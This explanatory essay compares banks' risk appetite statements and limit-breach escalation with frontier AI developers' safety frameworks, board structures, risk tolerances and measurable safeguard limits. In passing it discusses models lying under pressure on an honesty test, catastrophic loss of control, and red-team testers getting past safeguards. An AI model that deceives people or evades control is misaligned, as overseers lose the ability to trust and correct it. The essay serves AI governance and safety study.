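# Risk appetite statements and limit-breach escalation for the boards of frontier AI developers

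## What a risk appetite statement is, and who decides at banks and AI developers

A risk appetite statement is a document in which a company's board of directors sets out how much risk, and which kinds, the company may take to meet its goals. Large banks widely adopted these statements after the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Managers turn the statement into numerical limits for each part of the bank, and when a unit exceeds its limit, staff report the breach upward by a set route. The statement, the limits, the roles and the systems for measuring risk together form a risk appetite framework. A supervisor, a public authority that continuously examines a bank and can require changes, checks whether the bank follows its framework.

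Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a similar decision each time they consider releasing a model. The model may be very valuable to its users, but it may also help someone build a weapon, or it may act in ways its makers did not intend. Several developers publish policies on how they handle such risks, which raises the question of whether their boards could, like a bank's board, state in advance how much risk is acceptable and hold management to it.

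### From the 2008 crisis to the 2013 Principles

The demand for written statements came out of the 2008 financial crisis. In early 2009 the Senior Supervisors Group, a forum of financial supervisors from seven countries, asked twenty large firms to grade their own risk management and then interviewed fifteen of them. In *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), the group judged the grades too generous. It saw little evidence that boards set their firms' risk appetite or checked whether managers kept to it, and several firms admitted taking risks different from those their boards believed they were taking. A year later the group met directors and executives at fourteen global firms. Most of these firms now had a statement, but more than half reported that theirs had been in effect for a year or less, according to the group's *Observations on Developments in Risk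 Appetite Frameworks and IT Infrastructure* (2010). In February 2013 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation for the G20 governments, published a review of the weaknesses that the crisis had exposed in boards, in risk departments and in the independent checks on both (Financial Stability Board, 2013). Progress on risk appetite was uneven among the 36 banks and broker-dealers surveyed for the review, according to The Global Treasurer's *FSB Calls for More Work on Risk Governance* (2013). One of the review's five recommendations was that the FSB itself write guidance, which it published that November as *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013).

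The FSB wrote the Principles mainly for banks whose failure would endanger the wider financial system, and left smaller institutions to apply them in proportion to their size and complexity. It kept the twelve-page document general so that each bank could fit its framework to its own business.

One firm in the 2010 interviews called its statement a "mission statement for risk". Another had written into its statement that the board and senior management must understand every risk the firm ran. The firm said it therefore left a profitable line of business that nobody there understood well, and that other firms later lost heavily in the same line. This case shows how a statement might work, but it is weak evidence that statements usually do, because the firm was describing its own decision in hindsight and the Senior Supervisors Group named neither the firm nor the business.

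### Capacity, appetite, limit and profile

Before 2013, banks and national regulators used risk appetite terms in different senses, so the FSB set out common definitions. The example of a small invented bank shows how the four most important terms differ.

The bank has $10 billion of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. Regulators require it to keep at least $7 billion, so it can lose $3 billion without breaking the rule. That $3 billion is its risk capacity, the most risk it can bear with its present resources before it breaches a hard constraint. Besides capital, the Financial Stability Board counts the need for ready cash, obligations to customers and shareholders, and technical systems and expertise as constraints. A bank that cannot keep track of its trades may therefore reach its capacity with plenty of capital left.

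The board wants to stay well below a $3 billion loss. It decides to accept a loss of at most $1.8 billion even in a very bad year, one the bank expects once in 25 years, which leaves a buffer of $1.2 billion. This is the bank's risk appetite, the total amount and types of risk it is willing to take within its capacity. A board can also refuse some types of business at any size, and the FSB wants the statement to cover risks that are hard to quantify, such as reputational damage and money laundering.

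Management divides the $1.8 billion among the bank's activities. One trading desk receives a risk limit of $200 million, which means that the desk's positions should lose no more than that in the same very bad year.

Markets swing and the desk adds to its holdings. Risk staff calculate that a very bad year would now cost the desk $230 million. That figure is the desk's risk profile, an assessment of its risk at a given moment. The desk is $30 million over its limit, although it has lost no money and may even have made some that day. The bank as a whole may still be within its appetite. If the risk profile of all its activities together is $1.5 billion, it has $300 million to spare. The desk's limit gives warning while the bank's total risk is still some way below the board's figure, and further below the regulator's.

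Only the capital figures in this example come from the bank's accounts. The appetite, the limit and the profile all depend on an estimate of how bad a very bad year would be. If that estimate is poor, a bank can be in serious danger while staying within every limit. Before the crisis, many firms estimated losses from price movements over a short recent period. Many of them conceded to the Senior Supervisors Group in 2009 that this method does not capture the extreme outcomes for which a bank needs capital.

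The FSB also distinguishes gross exposure from net exposure, which is what remains after hedges, collateral and other protections. The AI counterpart of net exposure is residual risk, the risk that a model still poses after its developer accounts for the safeguards around it.

### Who does what at a bank

The Financial Stability Board sets out separate duties for each level of a bank. The chief executive, the chief financial officer and the chief risk officer write the first draft of the framework and the statement, and the board of directors approves both. The chief risk officer, who measures and controls risk independently of the units that earn the revenue, brings the proposed appetite to the board. Once the board approves it, the three executives translate it into limits. The board regularly compares the bank's risk profile with these limits and makes sure that somebody acts on breaches.

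The leaders of each business line, such as the head of the trading desk, manage their unit's risk and monitor its limits. The chief risk officer, who has different incentives, monitors the same limits separately. When a unit exceeds a limit, its leaders must promptly tell the chief risk officer and senior management. The chief risk officer must alert the board and the chief executive to any material breach that puts the whole bank at risk of exceeding its risk appetite. In the invented bank, the chief risk officer would probably not need to escalate the $30 million overshoot if the bank's total risk profile was $1.5 billion. If the total was $1.79 billion, there would be a good case for alerting the board. The chief executive writes the policy on when to tell the board and the supervisor about serious breaches.

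Internal audit, the department that tests the bank's own controls, is outside this chain. Its staff check whether the others identify and report breaches properly, and whether the bank's methods for measuring risk are sound. They report any serious deficiency to the board and senior management. A bank can also bring in an outside assessor for this work.

The FSB calls distinct responsibilities "essential", but the responsibilities it lists overlap. It gives the chief executive, the chief risk officer, the chief financial officer and the business lines the same duty, in nearly the same words, to act in good time when exposures exceed a limit. No executive can therefore disclaim the problem, but each can assume that another is dealing with it.

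The FSB is firmer about the board's role. At some banks, senior management approved the statement and the board only received and "noted" it. The FSB observed that boards that approve the statement tend to understand their bank's risk appetite better than boards that only note it. It gave no figures, and the cause could run the other way, since directors who already understand risk are more likely to insist on a vote. Still, voting plausibly improves understanding, because a director who must vote on a figure has a reason to ask where it came from. The FSB also advised supervisors to read board minutes and talk to directors to check that the board had not simply rubber-stamped management's proposal.

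Directors' expertise limits what their approval can achieve. In the 2010 interviews, the Senior Supervisors Group found that firms typically relied on a handful of directors who understood the exposures, while the rest lacked the background to participate fully. One director complained that he could not depend on many of his colleagues to think through hard questions with him. The group warned against such "two-speed boards".

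### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

An AI developer's closest equivalent to a risk appetite framework is its safety framework, a published policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as voluntary. The company issued the first version in September 2023, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, the third revision in about ten weeks.

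A central part of these policies is the capability threshold, a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers two examples: the ability to automate AI research and development, and the ability to help develop novel biological or chemical weapons. The developer tests a new model for such abilities. If the model has reached a threshold, or may have, the developer adds stronger protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security against model theft. It then judges whether the residual risk is low enough to proceed.

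Crossing a capability threshold therefore only changes what an AI developer must do, whereas exceeding a bank's risk limit breaks a rule. The developer is in breach if it runs the model without the safeguards that the threshold requires. The bank equivalent would be a rule that every trading desk above a certain size must have its own risk officer. A desk could grow past that size, but it would break the rule if it kept trading without the officer.

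### The deciding bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Two executives and two bodies matter for its risk decisions. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) describes both executives and one of the bodies, drawing on the company's prospectus and policy. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive post under the safety framework, share the final say on whether a risk assessment and the plans that follow from it are adequate. The board's safety and risk committee helps oversee the safety and security of the models.

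The fourth is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that elects a majority of the board and has no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported that four of its five seats were filled in October 2026. The trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation and chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs; and Ben Bernanke. Bernanke led the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, when it was one of the authorities behind the supervisors' reports of 2009 and 2010. The fifth seat fell vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become an Anthropic executive.

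The Trust elects four of the seven directors. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders keep 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post published six weeks before the listing, listed Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan in three of the Trust's four board seats, with the fourth empty since May. The other directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investors' representative, Yasmin Razavi. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, also chairs the board. The Financial Stability Board noted in 2013 that some countries were moving towards requiring bank boards to have a non-executive chair.

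OpenAI divides the work differently. Its internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (2026). Since October 2025, OpenAI's business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove all of the company's directors. The nonprofit's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across the whole enterprise and can halt a release.

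Many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so the committee's independence depends partly on who its members are. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions that the state's attorney general obtained on this point. The committee's chair, at first the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and receives the same papers as its directors. Within a year, the nonprofit also had to have at least two directors, including the chair, who did not serve on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026, is another nonprofit director who is not on the company's board.

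The Responsible Scaling Officer and the Safety Advisory Group are closest to a bank's chief risk officer, and the two board committees are closest to the risk committee of a bank's board. The biggest difference is that a bank's board approves a numerical limit in advance and its executives work within it, while executives at both AI developers judge each model as it comes. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate in Anthropic's prospectus for deferring such decisions to the board.

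At least one person on these bodies has estimated the risk numerically. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and called the figures subjective beliefs. They describe a risk profile for the whole world rather than for OpenAI alone. How much of that risk a single company's board should be willing to add is a question of risk appetite, and an estimate of the danger cannot answer it.

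## Stating how much deployment risk the board accepts

A bank's board starts its risk appetite statement from the loss the bank can absorb before breaching its capital requirements, but an AI developer's board has no comparable figure. Before setting a number, the developer's board has to decide whose losses it covers, what unit to use, and how to treat risks that rival models already pose.

### The missing risk capacity

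The invented bank's shareholders would bear the first $3 billion of its losses, and they elect the board that sets the appetite. Regulators make the bank keep the other $7 billion because its failure could also hurt depositors and the wider economy. The risk of harm to outsiders therefore constrains the board through the bank's own accounts.

An AI developer's accounts contain no such constraint. Suppose a company with $50 billion of assets releases a model that helps someone start an epidemic. If the epidemic does $50 billion of damage and a court holds the company liable for all of it, the company goes bankrupt. If the damage is $5 trillion, the company still loses only its $50 billion, and the remaining $4.95 trillion falls on people who own no shares and had no say in the release. A board that considered only the company's own losses would treat the two epidemics as equally bad.

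Researchers who study AI risk use separate terms for a company's own losses and for harm to society. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that "risk appetite" sometimes means a company's limit on business risks, such as lawsuits or a damaged reputation, and calls a limit on harm to society a "risk threshold". *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses "risk tolerance" instead, defined as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. Banks designed risk appetite statements to limit their own losses, but an AI board's statement would have to limit harm to society.

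### Who should set the tolerance

If outsiders bear most of the harm, a company's directors have a weak claim to decide how much of it is acceptable. Companies also lack information that governments hold, such as intelligence on who is trying to build biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide, and Campos and colleagues want regulators to do so through a democratic process. Regulators already set such limits in other dangerous industries. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that aircraft failures that prevent safe flight and landing occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant unacceptable if it exposes a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000.

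A regulator's risk threshold may have a weak basis. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

No regulator had set such a figure for AI when Campos and colleagues wrote, so developers were choosing one by default. A developer that releases a model with filters accepts whatever risk the filters leave, even if nobody there has estimated it. Outsiders can hardly infer that implicit tolerance from the company's safeguards, but they could dispute an explicit number. A number would also commit the company before it sees a new model's test results, when it has less reason to choose a convenient answer. If the company later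 loosened the number, outsiders would notice. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, give this as one of their main reasons for wanting explicit tolerances.

However, a company that must stay under its own risk limit has a motive to produce low estimates, and Koessler and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in AI risk estimates makes this easy. The objection is sound, but a company without a limit can be just as optimistic, and outsiders then have less to check. A published limit is fairly good evidence of how much risk the company is prepared to impose, though poor evidence that society accepts that risk. Campos and colleagues propose that developers consult the public before choosing the limit and justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests that third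 parties should ideally decide whether a developer's case for safety is adequate.

### Probabilities, capabilities or safeguards

A board can state its tolerance most directly by setting a maximum probability for a given amount of harm over a period. Campos and colleagues recommend this form, or, where the harm is hard to quantify, a maximum probability for a described event. One of their examples is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

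Some authors multiply probability by severity, but a board would also want to know how severe the damage could be. A 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage and a 0.001% yearly chance of $500 billion both give an expected loss of $5 million a year, yet society could recover far more easily from the smaller disaster. Where deaths are at stake, regulators more often set a separate limit for each size of accident.

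The board also needs to state whether its limit applies to each model or to the whole company. If it allowed each of ten releases a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, it would have accepted a total chance of about 1%. US regulators faced a similar choice with rocket launches. They once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, but later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total about the same. A bank's risk appetite covers the whole bank, so the closest equivalent is a single limit for all of a developer's models.

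The main weakness of probabilities is that nobody can yet estimate them well for AI. Koessler and colleagues point out that there have been few past incidents, that we poorly understand why AI systems fail, and that rare and extreme events are generally hard to estimate. They therefore advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now. Staff can test whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and the result is much less uncertain than an estimate of how many people will die.

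A capability is only a rough guide to risk, because the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how good society's defences are. Koessler and colleagues observed that developers mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was. A company that sets its thresholds this way could be strict about one hazard and lax about another without knowing it.

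A board could instead specify safeguards, for example by requiring security good enough to stop organised criminals from stealing a model. Auditors can check such a standard directly. But a company can meet it and still not know how much risk remains, and the standard becomes outdated as attackers improve. Anthropic used to list the controls that future models would need, but stopped because it found such lists "overly rigid".

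Campos and colleagues explain how the three units are connected. For a model with a given capability, there is a minimum strength of safeguards that keeps the risk within the level the board accepts. Any two of the three determine the third. Koessler and colleagues propose a procedure based on this, in which the company first states the risk it accepts, then works out which capabilities would exceed it, and from then on bases most decisions on those capabilities. In a bank's terms, the probability belongs in the board's statement, and the thresholds and safeguards among management's limits.

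This procedure does not remove the uncertainty, because deriving a capability threshold from a probability depends on the same poor estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore want the probability to inform decisions rather than determine them. For example, a company might have to notify its board or run extra tests whenever a risk estimate exceeds that probability.

### Absolute and marginal risk

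Suppose five companies already offer models that help an attacker about equally. If a sixth company releases a similar model, the attacker gains little, and the company can truthfully describe the model's marginal risk as small. The model's absolute risk, compared with a world that has no such models, may still be large.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. In version 3.0 of the policy, it separated the measures it would take alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it no longer implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together, and that if one company stopped to build safeguards while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of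 development. The company that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund give another reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a high threshold could have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. They also point out that the old policy was less absolute than it looked, because a footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protections.

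The collective-action argument depends on two predictions that are hard to test. One is that other developers would not slow down if one paused. Williams and Freund doubt this, because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted action on the wider problem. The other is that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which the company has an obvious interest in believing. But Williams and Freund do think the collective-action problem is real, and they came to view the change more favourably. They preferred an honest account of the company's constraints to a promise it would not keep. They still worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

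The main objection to marginal risk is that every company can use the same argument. In the example above, the first five companies could each have pointed to the other four. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that each developer might behave recklessly partly because it expected its competitors to. Stelling and colleagues later found that several developers measured risk relative to competitors, and thought this could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI is one of these developers. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. It had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk".

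The deployment risk a board accepts depends on the baseline used to measure it. When developers define capability thresholds, they often compare a model with a world that lacks today's AI. For example, Anthropic's baseline for its novel biological weapons threshold is access only to the best models of 2023, and OpenAI's baseline for its threshold on helping novices is the tools of 2021. If a developer then counts rivals' current models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it changes the baseline. The amount of risk it accepts can then rise whenever a competitor releases a badly protected model, without a vote by its own board.

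Anthropic partly limits this problem. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if it thinks it adds little to the total. If it relies on marginal risk, it must also publish a comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to alert the public. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These rules make the reasoning visible, but they don't cap the risk the company can accept. A board that wants a cap needs to measure risk against a baseline with a fixed date, and can ask for the marginal figure as well.

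### What current frameworks contain

OpenAI uses different thresholds for severe harm in two documents. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, severe harm includes a single incident to which a model materially contributes and that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. These figures match California's legal definition of catastrophic risk, which also counts serious injuries. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out OpenAI's own approach, has a far higher threshold of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

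Both definitions set how bad an event must be before the company counts it as severe. Neither is a risk appetite, because neither states what probability of such an event is acceptable.

To judge likelihood, OpenAI sorts models into three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For weapons, a second-tier model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and a third-tier model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Staff then assess the residual risk. If it exceeds "acceptable risk levels", the company does not deploy the model until further safeguards reduce it enough. OpenAI also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could overturn that judgement. Since it publishes no figure for an acceptable level, outsiders cannot tell whether a model meets it.

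Anthropic describes catastrophic risk in words, as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and deliberately does not adopt a legal definition with figures. In each Risk Report, the company explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. This test has no ceiling, so a large enough benefit could justify any amount of risk. A bank's trading desk, by contrast, may not exceed its limit just because a trade looks profitable. Many industries combine a ceiling with a balancing test. Regulators reject any risk above a certain level, whatever it would cost to reduce. In a band below that level, companies must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the gain.

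Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the listed capability levels automatically counts as acceptable. If a model reaches a misuse level, the company considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, how often related harms have occurred, and what other public models can do. The company gives no figures for this test and concedes its assessments will "often involve some level of subjective analysis".

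xAI, which develops the Grok models, once had numerical criteria. In its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) promised to deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK. That test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. These numbers were easy to check but told a board little. A model that lied in 49% of the cases would have passed, and xAI did not connect either rate to a probability of harm.

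The version of xAI's document that took effect on 30 June 2026 gives no numerical criteria (xAI, 2026). xAI promises to apply acceptance criteria with a safety margin to each risk, and to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. Two consecutive sentences in this passage are identical to OpenAI's, including a promise to review "risk tiers", although xAI's document sets out no tiers.

Both companies wrote these documents partly to meet the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires a developer to define how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, normally with measurable tiers of model capability and a safety margin. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives this step its own section in a template based on the code (METR, 2025). The code sets no maximum level of risk, so each developer chooses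 its own tolerance.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | Global catastrophe, in words | "Significant" or "severe" harm | "Severe or systemic" harm |
| Highest acceptable probability | None | None | None | None |
| Test for going ahead | Residual risk is acceptable | Benefits justify the risks | Residual risk is acceptable | Risks are acceptable, with a margin |
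| Scope of the test | Each model | All models in the report | Each model | Each model |
| Who adopts changes | Company; a board committee sees material updates | Board | Unnamed governance bodies review them | Not stated |

These documents meet part of the Financial Stability Board's description of a risk appetite statement. They are written down, name the main types of risk, and include qualitative rules for hazards that are hard to quantify. Anthropic comes closest on two further points, because its board approves changes to the policy and its reports assess the company's models together. OpenAI presents material updates to the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", which resembles how some bank boards only "noted" their statements. All four documents lack what the Financial Stability Board treats as the core of a statement, a maximum amount of each material risk that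 managers can translate into limits.

### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit, reached a similar conclusion from a larger sample. In December 2025 they published scores for twelve companies that had issued frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. A framework received 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the subject and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others reviewed all the scores.

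Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, of the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. Google DeepMind received 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have closed much of their shortfall with methods already in use.

Risk tolerance was among the weakest subjects. Meta led with 22%, ahead of OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. The researchers looked separately at three things:

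- **A tolerance in words.** Eight of the twelve companies scored at least 25%. Meta received 75% because it listed the catastrophic outcomes that it wanted to prevent for each type of risk.
- **A tolerance as probability and severity.** No company had one. Meta, OpenAI and Magic each received 10%, OpenAI for putting numbers on severe harm without saying how likely it could be.
- **A process for choosing the tolerance.** Almost every company scored 0% on seeking outside guidance and on justifying departures from the norms of other industries.

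The overall pattern is more reliable than the exact scores. Three of the researchers also helped write the framework by Campos and colleagues that supplied the criteria, so a company with a different but sensible approach could score badly. The study discloses that SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework. The researchers scored what companies had published rather than what they did, and did not judge whether thresholds were set at the right level. They also reported that no company specified a measurable threshold for its safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with xAI's limit of 1 in 20.

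Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have since replaced the versions the researchers scored. But the finding about probability still holds, because none of the three added a maximum probability of harm to its acceptance test.

### An illustrative statement

The example below shows how a board could fill that gap. Its lower definition of harm comes from California's law, and its probability for 1,000 deaths comes from the lenient end of the range that Koessler and colleagues found in other industries.

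Even the lenient end of the range may be too strict for a frontier developer. A company that agreed with Christiano's estimate of a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year could stay within a limit of 1 in a million only if it contributed less than one forty-thousandth of that risk. Otherwise, its board would have to either stop releasing models or accept far more risk than other industries do and defend that choice in public.

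The following sample statement is for an imaginary company, and its figures are examples, not recommendations. "This statement limits catastrophic harm to people outside the company. The board deals with financial and legal risks in a separate document. Expected revenue cannot justify a risk above these limits. In any twelve months, the board accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that the company's models, taken together, materially contribute to an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage anywhere in the world, and at most a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that they materially contribute to one that kills more than 1,000 people. Below these limits, management continues to reduce risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the gain. Staff measure the models' contribution against the tools available to the public at the end of 2023, and report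 marginal risk separately. A competitor's release does not raise the limits. Whatever the estimates, the company does not offer for download a model that can help a novice build a biological weapon, and does not deploy a model that its staff cannot shut down. Where credible estimates differ, the highest one counts. If tests cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, staff assume that it has. The chief risk officer proposes capability thresholds and safeguards, and shows the board how they keep risk within the limits. The board consults the public before it raises a limit and publishes its reasons. If a public authority sets a stricter limit, that limit applies."

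## Turning the statement into measurable limits

Managers cannot directly observe whether they are within the yearly chance of catastrophe their board has accepted, such as 1 in 10,000. Staff therefore need quantities they can measure before a release and keep measuring afterwards, like how often testers get past a model's safeguards. They also need a chain of reasoning that links those quantities to the board's figure, because otherwise a limit may be easy to check but have little to do with the danger.

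### What makes a good limit

The Financial Stability Board wants a bank's limits to be specific, measurable, reportable and regularly monitored, and not "overly complicated, ambiguous, or subjective". They should suit the positions the bank holds and rest on assumptions about the future as well as past results. A bank may look at its competitors' practice, but it should not set a limit strictly by comparison with them or simply adopt the regulator's maximum as its own. It also has to decide how many limits to have, since each extra one covers another risk but takes staff time to monitor.

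Regular measurement matters because risk can grow without anyone deciding to take more. When markets swing, the same bonds carry more risk, and a bank that does not measure again may exceed its risk capacity without knowing it. An AI model can also become riskier after release, even if its developer leaves it untouched, as users connect it to new tools and attackers share methods for defeating its filters. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat their capability tests at fixed intervals and whenever the effective computing power behind a model grows by a set proportion.

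OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework only partly avoids subjectivity. It describes automated tests with pass marks that OpenAI sets in advance, but the final decision on whether a model has reached a threshold depends on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The tiers also contain phrases such as "reasonably hardened targets". Two experts could follow the framework sensibly and still reach opposite answers about the same model.

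AI developers are especially tempted to compare themselves with peers, and several already rely on marginal risk. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of developers that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) uses the term "risk creep" for the way small marginal risks add up across the industry. Yet the forum also suggests, as one possible approach, that developers commit to standards as strict as the industry's current level. That would fail the Financial Stability Board's test, since the whole industry may be taking more risk than any single board would accept. Comparison with competitors is still a useful check, because a company whose limit is far looser than everyone else's should be able to explain why.

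### Risk indicators, control indicators and warning levels

Campos and colleagues divide the measurable quantities into two kinds. A key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a set of hacking exercises, is a proxy for the size of a danger. A key control indicator, such as the number of conversations per month in which users defeat the filters, is a proxy for how well the safeguards work.

Risk indicators and control indicators work in pairs. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a corresponding level. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, must have a defined level of security against theft. This requirement is meant to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. As with any capability threshold, reaching the score is not in itself a breach,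 but a developer that cannot reach the required security must halt development until it can.

Choosing the 60% is the hard part. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts a concrete question over several rounds, such as which tasks a model would have to perform before a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company rose by ten percentage points. Those tasks then become the benchmark, which ties the score to a real-world risk. They concede that such links between capabilities and risk are still hard to establish.

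Some risk indicators, such as how often criminals use language models, lie outside the company, and a developer that watches only its own test scores will miss a rise in them. Control indicators need to cover theft of the model as well as misuse by customers. For very capable models, Campos and colleagues also want positive evidence that the model will not cause harm by itself. They noted in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a method that gives strong assurance of this.

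Banks commonly set two levels for each indicator. Reaching the lower one, often called amber, breaks no rule but obliges managers to explain the rise and prepare a response. Exceeding the upper one, called red, is a breach. The Financial Stability Board expects managers to deal with exposures close to a limit as well as those above it, though it does not prescribe colours. Early warning matters even more for an AI developer, because strong protection against model theft takes a long time to build, whereas a trading desk can often sell a position within hours. A developer might set amber at 40% on the hacking exercises and red at 60%, and start building that protection when a model reaches amber.

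### A worked example

In this example, which uses illustrative figures, a board accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its models contribute to a mass-casualty event. It allocates 40% of that risk to biological weapons, which sets their limit at 1 in 2,500 per year, and the rest to cyberattacks, loss of control and other hazards. Campos and colleagues compare this to dividing a budget, and suggest that a company expecting large benefits from one capability might allocate more of its accepted risk to that capability.

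Staff now need to express this share as something they can test. They ask biosecurity experts how a disaster would come about, and simplify the answer to three steps. Someone makes a serious attempt to build a weapon with the model's help, the safeguards fail to stop the model from helping, and the attempt then succeeds. The experts expect two serious attempts a year. They put the chance that an attempt succeeds once the safeguards have failed at 1%. The yearly risk is therefore:

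2 attempts × safeguard-failure rate × 0.01

This must not exceed 0.0004, so the safeguards may fail in at most 2% of serious attempts, or one in fifty.

To check the limit, the company hires testers to act as attackers. Suppose they make 150 independent attempts and the safeguards stop them all. If the safeguards' true failure rate were 2%, each attempt would have a 98% chance of being stopped, and the chance of stopping all 150 would be 0.98 to the power of 150, or just under 5%. A higher failure rate would make this result even less likely, so staff can report with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%. The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If no test finds a failure, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of tests, and 3 divided by 150 is 2%.

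Now suppose the safeguards fail three times in 150 attempts. The observed rate of 2% looks acceptable, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. The company has not shown that it is within the limit, so under this rule it is in breach. If the board looked only at the observed rate, safeguards that really fail 4% of the time would pass about one in seven such tests of 150 attempts.

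The table shows several possible results, with a warning level of 1% added below the limit.

| Attempts | Safeguard failures | Observed rate | Upper bound (95%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% | Below the warning level |
| 300 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | Amber |
| 150 | 0 | 0% | 2.0% | Amber |
| 150 | 1 | 0.7% | 3.1% | Red: breach |
| 150 | 3 | 2.0% | 5.1% | Red: breach |

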